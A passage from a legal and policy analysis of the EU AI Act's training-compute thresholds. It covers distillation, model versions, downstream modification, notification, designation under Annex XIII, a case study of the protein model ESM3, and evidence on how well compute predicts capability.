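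Distillation is the hardest case. A developer trains a smaller model on answers generated by a large "parent" or "teacher" model, and the smaller model picks up some of the parent's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the parent has 100 billion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, its training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating ten billion tokens of training text with it requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the text stays private, the developer of the smaller model adds the 2 × 10^21 to its cumulative count but not the parent's 6 × 10^24, which is 3,000 times as much.

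Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. They argue that a developer should count all the compute it uses on the way to the final product, including the training of a teacher model, because a narrow count can make a powerful model seem to have needed little compute. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of six million dollars left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. By their account, the developer trained V3 partly on R1's outputs. They were writing before the final Guidelines and understood the draft to support their position, but the Commission then decided against it.

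The Commission does not explain why it leaves out the parent model's compute, but there are good reasons to do so. A company that buys answers from a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used. Counting the parent would also inflate the figures for small models. Any model that learned from a few thousand answers written by a model above 10^25 FLOP would itself count as above 10^25, and the Act would presume that it had systemic risk. The rule proposed by Casper and colleagues would avoid some of these results because it would exempt resources that are already free and open to everyone. Their rule makes most sense where one developer trains both models, because that developer knows the parent's compute and has paid for it.

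Casper and colleagues also noticed that if open resources are exempt, a developer could publish part of its own work shortly before using it and so remove it from the count. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months. The Commission's Guidelines currently set no such condition for synthetic data, so a provider that generates a large set of synthetic text and posts it online can apparently leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. This does not work with weights, because a provider that builds on published weights has to include the compute used to produce them.

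### Versions of the same model

The count also depends on what belongs to one model. Companies release new versions every few months, shrink models to run on phones, and merge one version with another. The European Commission therefore treats everything that the provider does to a model from the large pre-training run onwards, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model. The Commission mentions distillation as one technique that makes narrower boundaries hard to draw.

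A provider's distilled versions of a model normally share the original's legal position. If a company trains a large general-purpose model and then distils it into a small one with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, it cannot treat the small version as a separate model below the threshold. The small version comes under the same copyright policy and duty to publish a training-content summary. Compute also accumulates, so a model released below 10^25 FLOP can pass that figure if its provider keeps training it.

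This rule fits best when the small version starts from the large one's weights, for instance after the developer has removed parts of the network. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the provider pre-trains the small model separately and uses the large one only to generate training text. Under the European Commission's online answers, the test is whether a model derives from the same large pre-training run, and a model with its own run does not clearly meet it. If the small model counts as a separate model, its provider applies the thresholds to it without counting the compute used to train the large model.

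An earlier AI Office draft would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. The Commission dropped these thresholds because it found it hard to define which changes matter. It now treats all versions from one pre-training run as one model, for legal certainty.

Under the broad definition, a provider that releases a version in 2026 under a new name may have until August 2027 to comply if that version comes from a pre-training run whose first version was on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission accepts this, and adds that people may need unpublished technical details to determine whether a release is a new model. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which deadline applies.

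The Guidelines have no specific rule for distillation by a different company. The second company collects the parent model's outputs and does not touch its weights, so the natural reading is that it trains a new model. It then compares its own training compute with the 10^23 FLOP threshold. If it uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP, its model is below the threshold, however large the parent was, and the company has the basic duties only if the model is general enough to count as an exception. The parent's provider would have those duties from the start if it made the same small model from the parent's weights.

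### Changing another company's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own material, such as legal texts or customer emails. Under the Guidelines, such a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third as much compute as training the original model. In its FAQ on the Guidelines, the Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

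Some providers fine-tune a model on data their customers upload but keep the weights themselves, so it can be unclear who made the modification. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the modification is the provider's own, it is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third rule does not apply.

The Commission uses a share of the original compute because training on a given text takes more compute for a larger model. If the number of parameters, P, stays the same, it cancels out when 6 × P × D is applied to both the original training and the modification. The modifier then exceeds the limit by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, the limit is six trillion, or 60 million books at 100,000 tokens each, whatever the model's size.

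The draft instead used an absolute limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 threshold that the AI Office was then proposing. A modifier would have reached that limit after training a one-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens, or a 100-billion-parameter model on only 5.5 billion. Two companies training on the same archive could therefore have had different duties merely because one started from a larger model.

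A modifier cannot apply the relative limit if it neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, which many providers keep secret. In that case, the Guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For a model above the relevant threshold, this fallback is lower than the real limit. For example, a model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23, about seven times the fallback. A modifier near the fallback limit therefore has good reason to ask the original provider for the compute figure.

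If a modifier crosses this threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and training-content summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

The final version leaves a gap that the draft had closed. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 2 × 10^24 on it, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. Under the draft, the AI Office would have added the two figures and treated the company as the provider of a model with systemic risk, if the company knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. Under the final criterion, the company is not normally a provider, because the modification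 took only 22% of the original compute, less than one-third. The original model also remains below 10^25. The Commission could still argue that the change in capability was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near any of these lines. If a company takes a model with eight billion parameters and trains it on one billion tokens, about 10,000 books, the compute is:

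6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 1/700 of the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22, and about 1/70 of the threshold in the draft. To reach the fallback threshold, the company would have to train on about seven million books, or on the same 10,000 books about 700 times. Below that threshold, it has no duty under the Commission's criterion to publish a summary of the books it used.

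## The 10^25 test for systemic risk, and designation by the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the wording in force on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a general-purpose AI model can enter the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

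Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities under point (a) of Article 51(1) if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is therefore evidence of capability, and the provider may dispute the presumption.

### How the figure entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules based on training compute because ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations. CERRE also attributes the compute thresholds for both classes of model to lawmakers, but the Commission set the lower one later.

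The provisional agreement that the Council and Parliament reached in December 2023 already included the 10^25 figure. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an unofficial copy of that agreement, has the same two routes, the same presumption and the same power for the Commission to change the figure.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the lawmakers' reasoning. They regarded compute as one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do, and noted that a model's full abilities may become clear only after its release. A company knows its training compute much earlier. The recital does not explain why the threshold is 10^25 rather than 10^24 or 10^26, but describes it as an initial figure to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

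### A fixed figure for a moving standard

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Commission confirms in its Guidelines that the level of capability is not fixed. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission or the legislature changes it. Over time, the presumption therefore covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced, and their providers have to argue that these models should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

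On the wording of Article 51(1)(a), a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP also belongs to the systemic-risk class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission is supposed to specify those tools by delegated act. It could draw on the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a method that outside experts devised for identifying such models from benchmark scores.

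Until the Commission specifies the tools for assessing high-impact capabilities, it recognises only two events that oblige a provider to notify it. These are reaching 10^25 FLOP and modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities heavily enough to become its provider. Article 52(1) is broader and requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and it matches the best models on every published benchmark. Under the wording of Article 51, the model would be classified as having systemic risk, but on the Commission's reading the company would not have to notify anyone. The Commission would probably have to designate the model to settle the matter.

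### Notifying the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

A company's notification to the Commission can be due before training ends, or even before it starts. Companies reserve chips for large pre-training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the run begins. If a company decides in January to spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a run starting in March, its two-week notification period begins in January.

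A company that expects to stay below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission yet, but it has to track its compute throughout the model's life. If it later plans further training that will take the total past 10^25, it has two weeks from when it knows this to notify the Commission.

The Commission's reading is somewhat stricter than the Act. Article 52 refers to a crossing that has become known, whereas the Guidelines may require notification as soon as a provider can foresee that a crossing is "reasonably likely". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, proposed notification when a company commits resources to pre-training and recommended more clarity about how certain the company has to be. The Guidelines adopt much the same timing but don't attach a probability to "reasonably likely".

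The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it. Two significant figures are more precise than the permitted 30% error justifies, but they are still useful to the Commission, which considers how far a model is above the threshold when a provider disputes the classification.

A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine. The Commission can also designate the model once it finds out, and the provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition.

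### Disputing the presumption

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, in its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities.

The burden of proof is on the provider, which has to submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that might affect them, such as the architecture, the selection of training data, the training techniques and the tools the model will be able to use. The arguments must be strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is a demanding standard, especially since many providers will have to notify before they have a finished model to test.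 They can instead submit forecasts that the model will not be among the best, for example by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models they have trained.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It considers actual or forecast benchmark scores and how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 that trails the leading models on most benchmarks therefore has a much better case than one with a model at 10^26.

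A provider could also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission rejects this argument when it rests on safety measures, because in its view such a model still poses risks that the provider has to keep assessing and mitigating. This position makes practical sense because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risk. If doing so took a model out of the systemic-risk class, the duty to maintain the safety measures would end as soon as they worked. The measures still count towards compliance with Article 55.

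The rule is less clear when the safety measure is part of the model's training. A developer might leave virology papers out of the training data to make the model less useful for building biological weapons. The Commission could call this a mitigation, which does not count, but its own list of information that bears on capabilities includes data selection. The developer's argument would probably fail either way, because the model would still match its rivals at everything else.

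Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider may also see the file, except for other parties' confidential information. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as having systemic risk, and the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for that classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and submitting arguments does not suspend the duties, so the provider must comply with Article 55 while it waits.

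If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider has to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later.

Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines provide a procedure for removing the systemic-risk classification from a model that was among the most capable when its provider notified it but has since fallen behind. The provider can present arguments with its notification, and only providers of designated models have a formal right to ask for reassessment. The provider could still write to the Commission later, but the Act does not require the Commission to act on the request.

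### Designation and the criteria in Annex XIII

Designation lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk even if the compute presumption doesn't cover it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported in August 2026 that the panel had 60 independent experts.

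Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and specific types of input and output such as biological sequences;
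- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it;
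- (g) the number of registered end users.

The Act does not weight these criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Only the criterion for business users includes a number, and passing 10,000 creates a presumption about the model's reach. The Commission still has to make an overall assessment before it designates the model.

It is uncertain whether the Commission could designate a model mainly because many people use it. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Recital 111 mentions significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission, concludes that the Commission can legally take reach into account. The study points out that a biased chatbot with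 millions of users can influence public opinion without being especially capable.

Article 3(65) is an obstacle to designating a model for its reach alone, because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that this definition ties even the broader criteria of Annex XIII to the most advanced models, although much weaker ones can cause large-scale discrimination or misinformation. The text of the Act gives their reading some support. A provider whose model was designated only for its number of users could argue in court that the model presents no systemic risk as the Act defines it, while the Commission would rely on the word "impact" in Article 51. The designation would be easier to defend if the Commission also had evidence of strong capabilities.

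A provider's duties under such a designation start when the Commission informs it. Six months after the decision, the provider can request a reassessment, giving objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

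Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or designated any model, so there is no decision showing how it weighs the seven criteria.

Annex XIII matters to rightsholders because it shows that the Act's drafters did not consider compute sufficient on its own. For systemic risk, they added criteria that include data, kinds of output and numbers of users. They wrote no similar list for the definition of a general-purpose model, which determines who needs a copyright policy and a training-content summary. The Commission cannot use Annex XIII to fill that gap, because Article 51 applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The list would also need changes to serve copyright purposes, because it uses the size of the data set as a sign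 of capability and has no criterion for whether the data include protected works.

### Changing the criteria by delegated act

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission judges when a change is necessary. Article 52(4) also empowers it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. Neither change requires a new law, but the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, which they can extend by another three.

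The Commission can use delegated acts to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks alongside it. Removing compute from the test altogether would probably require amending the Act, because a delegated act may change only the non-essential elements of a law.

The Commission has discussed changing the threshold for more than a year without doing so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the figure, which France and Germany wanted to raise. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" work on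 criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3) since then. If the priorities in the note still hold, the Commission is likely to change the figure before it adds any benchmarks, and the test would then still depend on compute alone.

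### A test case: the protein model ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein design models from EvolutionaryScale. A user gives the model a partial description of a protein, which can cover its amino acid chain, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. The three versions have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the other two are available only through the company's interface, which has safety filters.

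Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Commission should designate the model even though they put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. They try to show that ESM3 could help someone build a biological weapon, that it can count as general-purpose, and that it meets enough of the criteria in Annex XIII.

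Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests and weaponisation. Making several steps easier can raise an attack's chance of success even if none becomes trivial. They focus on the smallest version of ESM3 because a malicious user can copy it and run it without the company's filters.

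The researchers based these qualitative judgements on ESM3's documentation and acknowledge that they did not validate them by measurement. They also acknowledge that their chain simplifies the practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and a laboratory. Researchers also disagree about the real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues, whom the paper cites, consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to it. The paper gives the Commission a reason to investigate, but a designation would need stronger evidence to survive in court. An alert from the scientific panel could help provide that evidence.

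The hardest step is deciding whether ESM3 is general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it does not appear to be covered as the rules stand. ESM3 clearly meets one of the three parts of the definition in Article 3(63), since other software can use its output. The other two, significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, depend on whether a model can be general within a single field. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their shapes, find sequences that would fold into a given shape and annotate functions. A biologist might well call these distinct tasks, though most other people may see them as variations on one task.

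Recital 98 supports the researchers' view, because ESM3 has more than a billion parameters and learned through self-supervision, by predicting the hidden parts of proteins. Recital 99 is less helpful, since its examples are text, audio, images and video. The Guidelines are the main obstacle. Their criterion requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and the Commission's reasons for including language suggest that it means human language. One of the Guidelines' examples of an excluded model is a model of "physical systems", which Qureshi and colleagues find very similar to ESM3.

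The Guidelines are somewhat more flexible than this suggests. The physical-systems example applies only if the model can competently perform just a narrow set of tasks, which is the point in dispute. Paragraph 20 allows exceptions for models that fail the criterion. The Commission also treats image generators as general-purpose because they can produce so many kinds of picture, and one could argue the same for a model that can design proteins for medicine, agriculture and industry.

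There is a problem with the paper's compute figure, however. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version and conclude that it exceeds the 10^23 threshold tenfold. They also report 771 billion training tokens. The Commission's shortcut for language models, which should be roughly right here, gives a very different result for 1.4 billion parameters:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

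This is about 1/165 of the figure in the paper. For the 98-billion-parameter version, the same calculation gives 4.5 × 10^23, or 1.07 × 10^24 if the developers went through the data two or three times. The published figure most likely belongs to the largest version. If so, the downloadable version, which worries the researchers most, is at about 1/15 of the lower threshold and 1/1,500 of the upper one. It would fail both conditions of the Commission's criterion, and the case for treating it as general-purpose would depend entirely on paragraph 20.

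If ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission could consider designating it under the criteria in Annex XIII. Qureshi and colleagues rely on the annex's mention of biological sequences and on peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a leading model for protein design.

The reference to biological sequences is their best textual argument, and it also supports the previous step. Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, so the drafters must have thought that a general-purpose model could work with such sequences. But they may have had in mind a chatbot that can also read DNA, in which case the reference would not support the argument about a model that handles only proteins.

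Whether ESM3 is advanced enough depends on which models it is compared with. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so it is far less capable overall than the most advanced general-purpose models. But point (d) of the annex refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind of input and output, which suggests that the Commission may compare a protein model with other protein models. ESM3 was among the most advanced protein models when its developers described it in 2024. The Commission would have to check whether it still is, and whether the smallest version ever was.

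EvolutionaryScale could also object that Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The company would have some difficulty relying on this exemption for the versions it licenses commercially, but the downloadable version is free for academic and research use.

Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, but would also like the Commission to revise its Guidelines, by dropping the language requirement or accepting models that are general only within a specialised field. A more robust but slower solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

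The Commission would do better to revise the Guidelines first, which it can do alone. If it designated ESM3 while its published criterion still required language, images or video, EvolutionaryScale could fairly complain that the company had relied on the Commission's own interpretation. Designation would also come too late to control copies of the small version that people have already downloaded, though it could affect how the company releases later models.

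Beyond its effect on biological risk, a broader reading of "general-purpose" would require the provider of a protein model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, even though protein databases raise few of the copyright problems that newspapers and novels do. The Act uses one definition for both the safety and copyright duties, so the Commission cannot widen it for safety reasons without extending the copyright duties to the same models.

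## What compute does and does not measure

Both thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute can do more things and do them better. For language models, research supports this only in part. Training compute predicts fairly well how accurately a model guesses the next word of a text. It predicts the model's average score across many tests less well, and it is a poor predictor of whether the model can do any particular task.

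### The case for compute

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* by Heim and Koessler (2024). They argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that need oversight and closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, it is a number, developers know it early in a model's life, and outsiders can check it.

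When a measure is used only to select models for closer review, some mistakes are acceptable because the review will correct them. This works reasonably well at 10^25 FLOP, where a provider can dispute the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. It works less well at 10^23 FLOP, because nobody routinely examines models below that figure.

Compute also tracks spending, as Erben and colleagues point out in their study for the Commission. (Heim is a co-author, so it is not an independent endorsement.) They cite an estimate of roughly 7 million dollars for 10^25 FLOP, a cost that keeps most small companies below the upper threshold. At the same price per operation, 10^23 FLOP would cost about 70,000 dollars. Many small firms and university departments could afford that, so the argument does little to support the lower threshold.

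Knowing a model's status early also matters most at the upper threshold, because the Commission wants notice of a very large model before training starts, when there is nothing to test. At 10^23 FLOP no notification is due, and a developer could test its finished model before releasing it. But it would only then learn that it should have had a copyright policy while it was collecting data.

Outsiders can check compute more easily in principle than in practice. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer used and for how long, so they could confirm a developer's figure. But Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, that the Commission's legal power to obtain such records is unclear, and that a determined developer could split its training among several cloud companies. The Commission could also compare a provider's hardware-based estimate with one based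 on model size, but even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three non-profit groups ask EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute.

### From compute to capability

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss is a measure of its prediction errors. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to compute, data and model size. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models by researchers at Epoch AI, in which larger runs reached lower loss. The pattern is regular enough that companies can roughly forecast how well a model will predict text before they pay to train it.

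The AI Act, however, is concerned with what a model can do rather than with its loss, and Erben and colleagues find weaker evidence that compute predicts what a model can do. Compute correlates weakly with total performance over many tasks. It does not reliably predict performance on any single task, where the developer's choice of training techniques can matter more.

This is less of a problem for the lower threshold than for the upper one. Article 3(63) is about competence at a wide range of tasks, so a measure that gives some indication of average ability is at least relevant. But systemic risk can come from a single ability, such as finding flaws in software. A developer that trains a model intensively on hacking might produce a more dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP than another company's ordinary chatbot trained with 2 × 10^25.

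The comparison of 231 models also covers only language models, while the Commission applies the same 10^23 figure to image and video generators.

Total training compute also does not show how a developer divided that compute between model size and data. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that some ratios of compute to data give better results than others, and that pushing one input far beyond the best ratio brings diminishing returns. On the Commission's list, a model with 600 million parameters passes the lower threshold with about 60,000 training tokens per parameter, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls short of it with about 870. The scaling laws give no reason to think that the smaller model is more capable, and if anything the diminishing returns suggest the reverse.

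### Efficiency and small models

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. According to Erben and colleagues, Hooker argued that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable and that small models often outperformed larger ones.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this. Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute through better data, better designs and new training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a company that needed 10^23 FLOP to train a useful chatbot in 2025 could train an equally good one with 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 2027, well below the threshold.

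Efficiency gains affect the two thresholds differently. Article 3(63) describes a level of ability that does not rise when the best models improve, so if companies need less compute every year to reach it, the 10^23 figure ought to fall over time. The systemic-risk class is relative to the most advanced models, and developers have tended to use their efficiency gains for bigger training runs. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Three more years at that rate would multiply the largest runs by 64 to 125, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models ought to rise, though it would have to fall if efficiency improved faster than training budgets grew. So far the Commission has raised the lower figure and left the upper one unchanged.

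The evidence on small models is more mixed than Hooker's objection suggests. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems. Erben and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned much smaller models on high-quality synthetic exercises. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68%, with fine-tuning that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

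Those are large gains for very little compute, but on one kind of task. Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack the ability of larger ones to reason flexibly across different fields, which is closer to what the Act means by generality. They cite Hsiao and Dutta (2025), whose results suggest that reasoning improves markedly across a broader range of tests from about 1.6 billion parameters. By the Commission's formula, training a model of that size on three trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, and it would need about ten trillion tokens to reach 10^23. If Hsiao and Dutta are right, some models with fairly broad reasoning ability are below the lower threshold. But this is one recent result, and good reasoning scores alone do not make a model competent at a wide range of tasks.

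### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Their gains come partly from reinforcement learning after pre-training and partly from the extra compute they use on each question (inference compute).

Post-training, meaning everything after the pre-training run, used to take a small share of a model's compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of fine-tuning for Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek, by contrast, used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. Erben and colleagues warn that R1 is a single case, and that in 2025 DeepSeek was the only developer of such models to have published details of this kind.

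If R1 is typical, models trained with the same total compute can have quite different abilities. One company might use 10^25 FLOP on pre-training alone. Another might reach the same total by using 8 × 10^24 on pre-training and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The second model would probably be much better at mathematics and programming.

Caputo argued in early 2025 that laws such as the AI Act target scale because only a few rich companies could afford the largest pre-training runs, and because the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the most capability that companies can get from larger pre-training runs alone, given their resources. One limit is data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text and that leading models had already used around 15 trillion. If companies find other ways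 to improve models, more of them can reach the frontier, and a regulator can no longer keep track of it by watching a handful of firms.

Caputo predicted that the 10^25 figure in Article 51 would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it is the article's only definite cut-off. The figure would also miss the gains from reasoning unless regulators stretched the words "cumulative amount of computation" quite far. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, a legal news summary from February 2025, similarly lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as problems for classification by compute.

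The Commission's Guidelines, published a few months later, interpreted the wording somewhat more broadly. The cumulative count includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, which weakens Caputo's objection at the upper threshold. The objection is still fair at the lower threshold, where the narrower count may leave out much of the reinforcement learning. Neither count includes inference compute after release. Caputo acknowledges that researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether pre-training was reaching a limit, but the argument does not depend on the answer. Training compute becomes a worse measure once other methods add a lot of capability, even if larger pre-training runs keep improving models.

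### Four ways round a threshold

Some techniques let a developer build a more capable model without a matching increase in training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four of them and estimate the effect of each. All four are ordinary engineering methods that a company might use for reasons unrelated to the law. The paper covers both the AI Act and a US executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

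| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Does the EU's cumulative count include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | A gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Yes, for the same provider |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Not the compute that trained a teacher model |
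| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20% to 76% less training compute | Yes, including the smaller model's training |
| Extra inference compute | Lets the model do more work on each question | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | No |

Fine-tuning was a bigger problem for the US order, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning compute counted toward its threshold. Under the AI Act it does count, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by stopping just below 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuning heavily. The rule is looser when a different company does the fine-tuning. The Commission's limit in that case is one third of the original compute, while Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States start counting fine-tuning at 15%.

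Model reuse covers distillation and two related methods. In kickstarting, a teacher model guides a new model early in its training. In reincarnation, a developer uses the products of earlier training, such as a trained model or its data, instead of starting from scratch. If reuse cut the compute needed tenfold, a company could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would normally take 5 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for this reduction when they apply a threshold to such a model. The Commission did not adopt that idea, which would require it to estimate how much each model had gained from its teacher.

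Model expansion reduces total training compute, even though the EU counts every stage. If a large model would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, a 76% saving brings the total to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The saving might simply be good engineering, but the model would be about as capable as one the Act presumes to have systemic risk.

Extra inference compute has the largest effect. On these figures, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 if it used 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer. For mathematics and programming, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The developer or its customer pays for the extra inference compute with every question, so no company would do this for all the users of a popular chatbot.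 It could make sense for a few hard and valuable problems, possibly including the design of a cyberattack.

These numbers are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the numbers come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and that the effect of inference compute holds only within certain limits.

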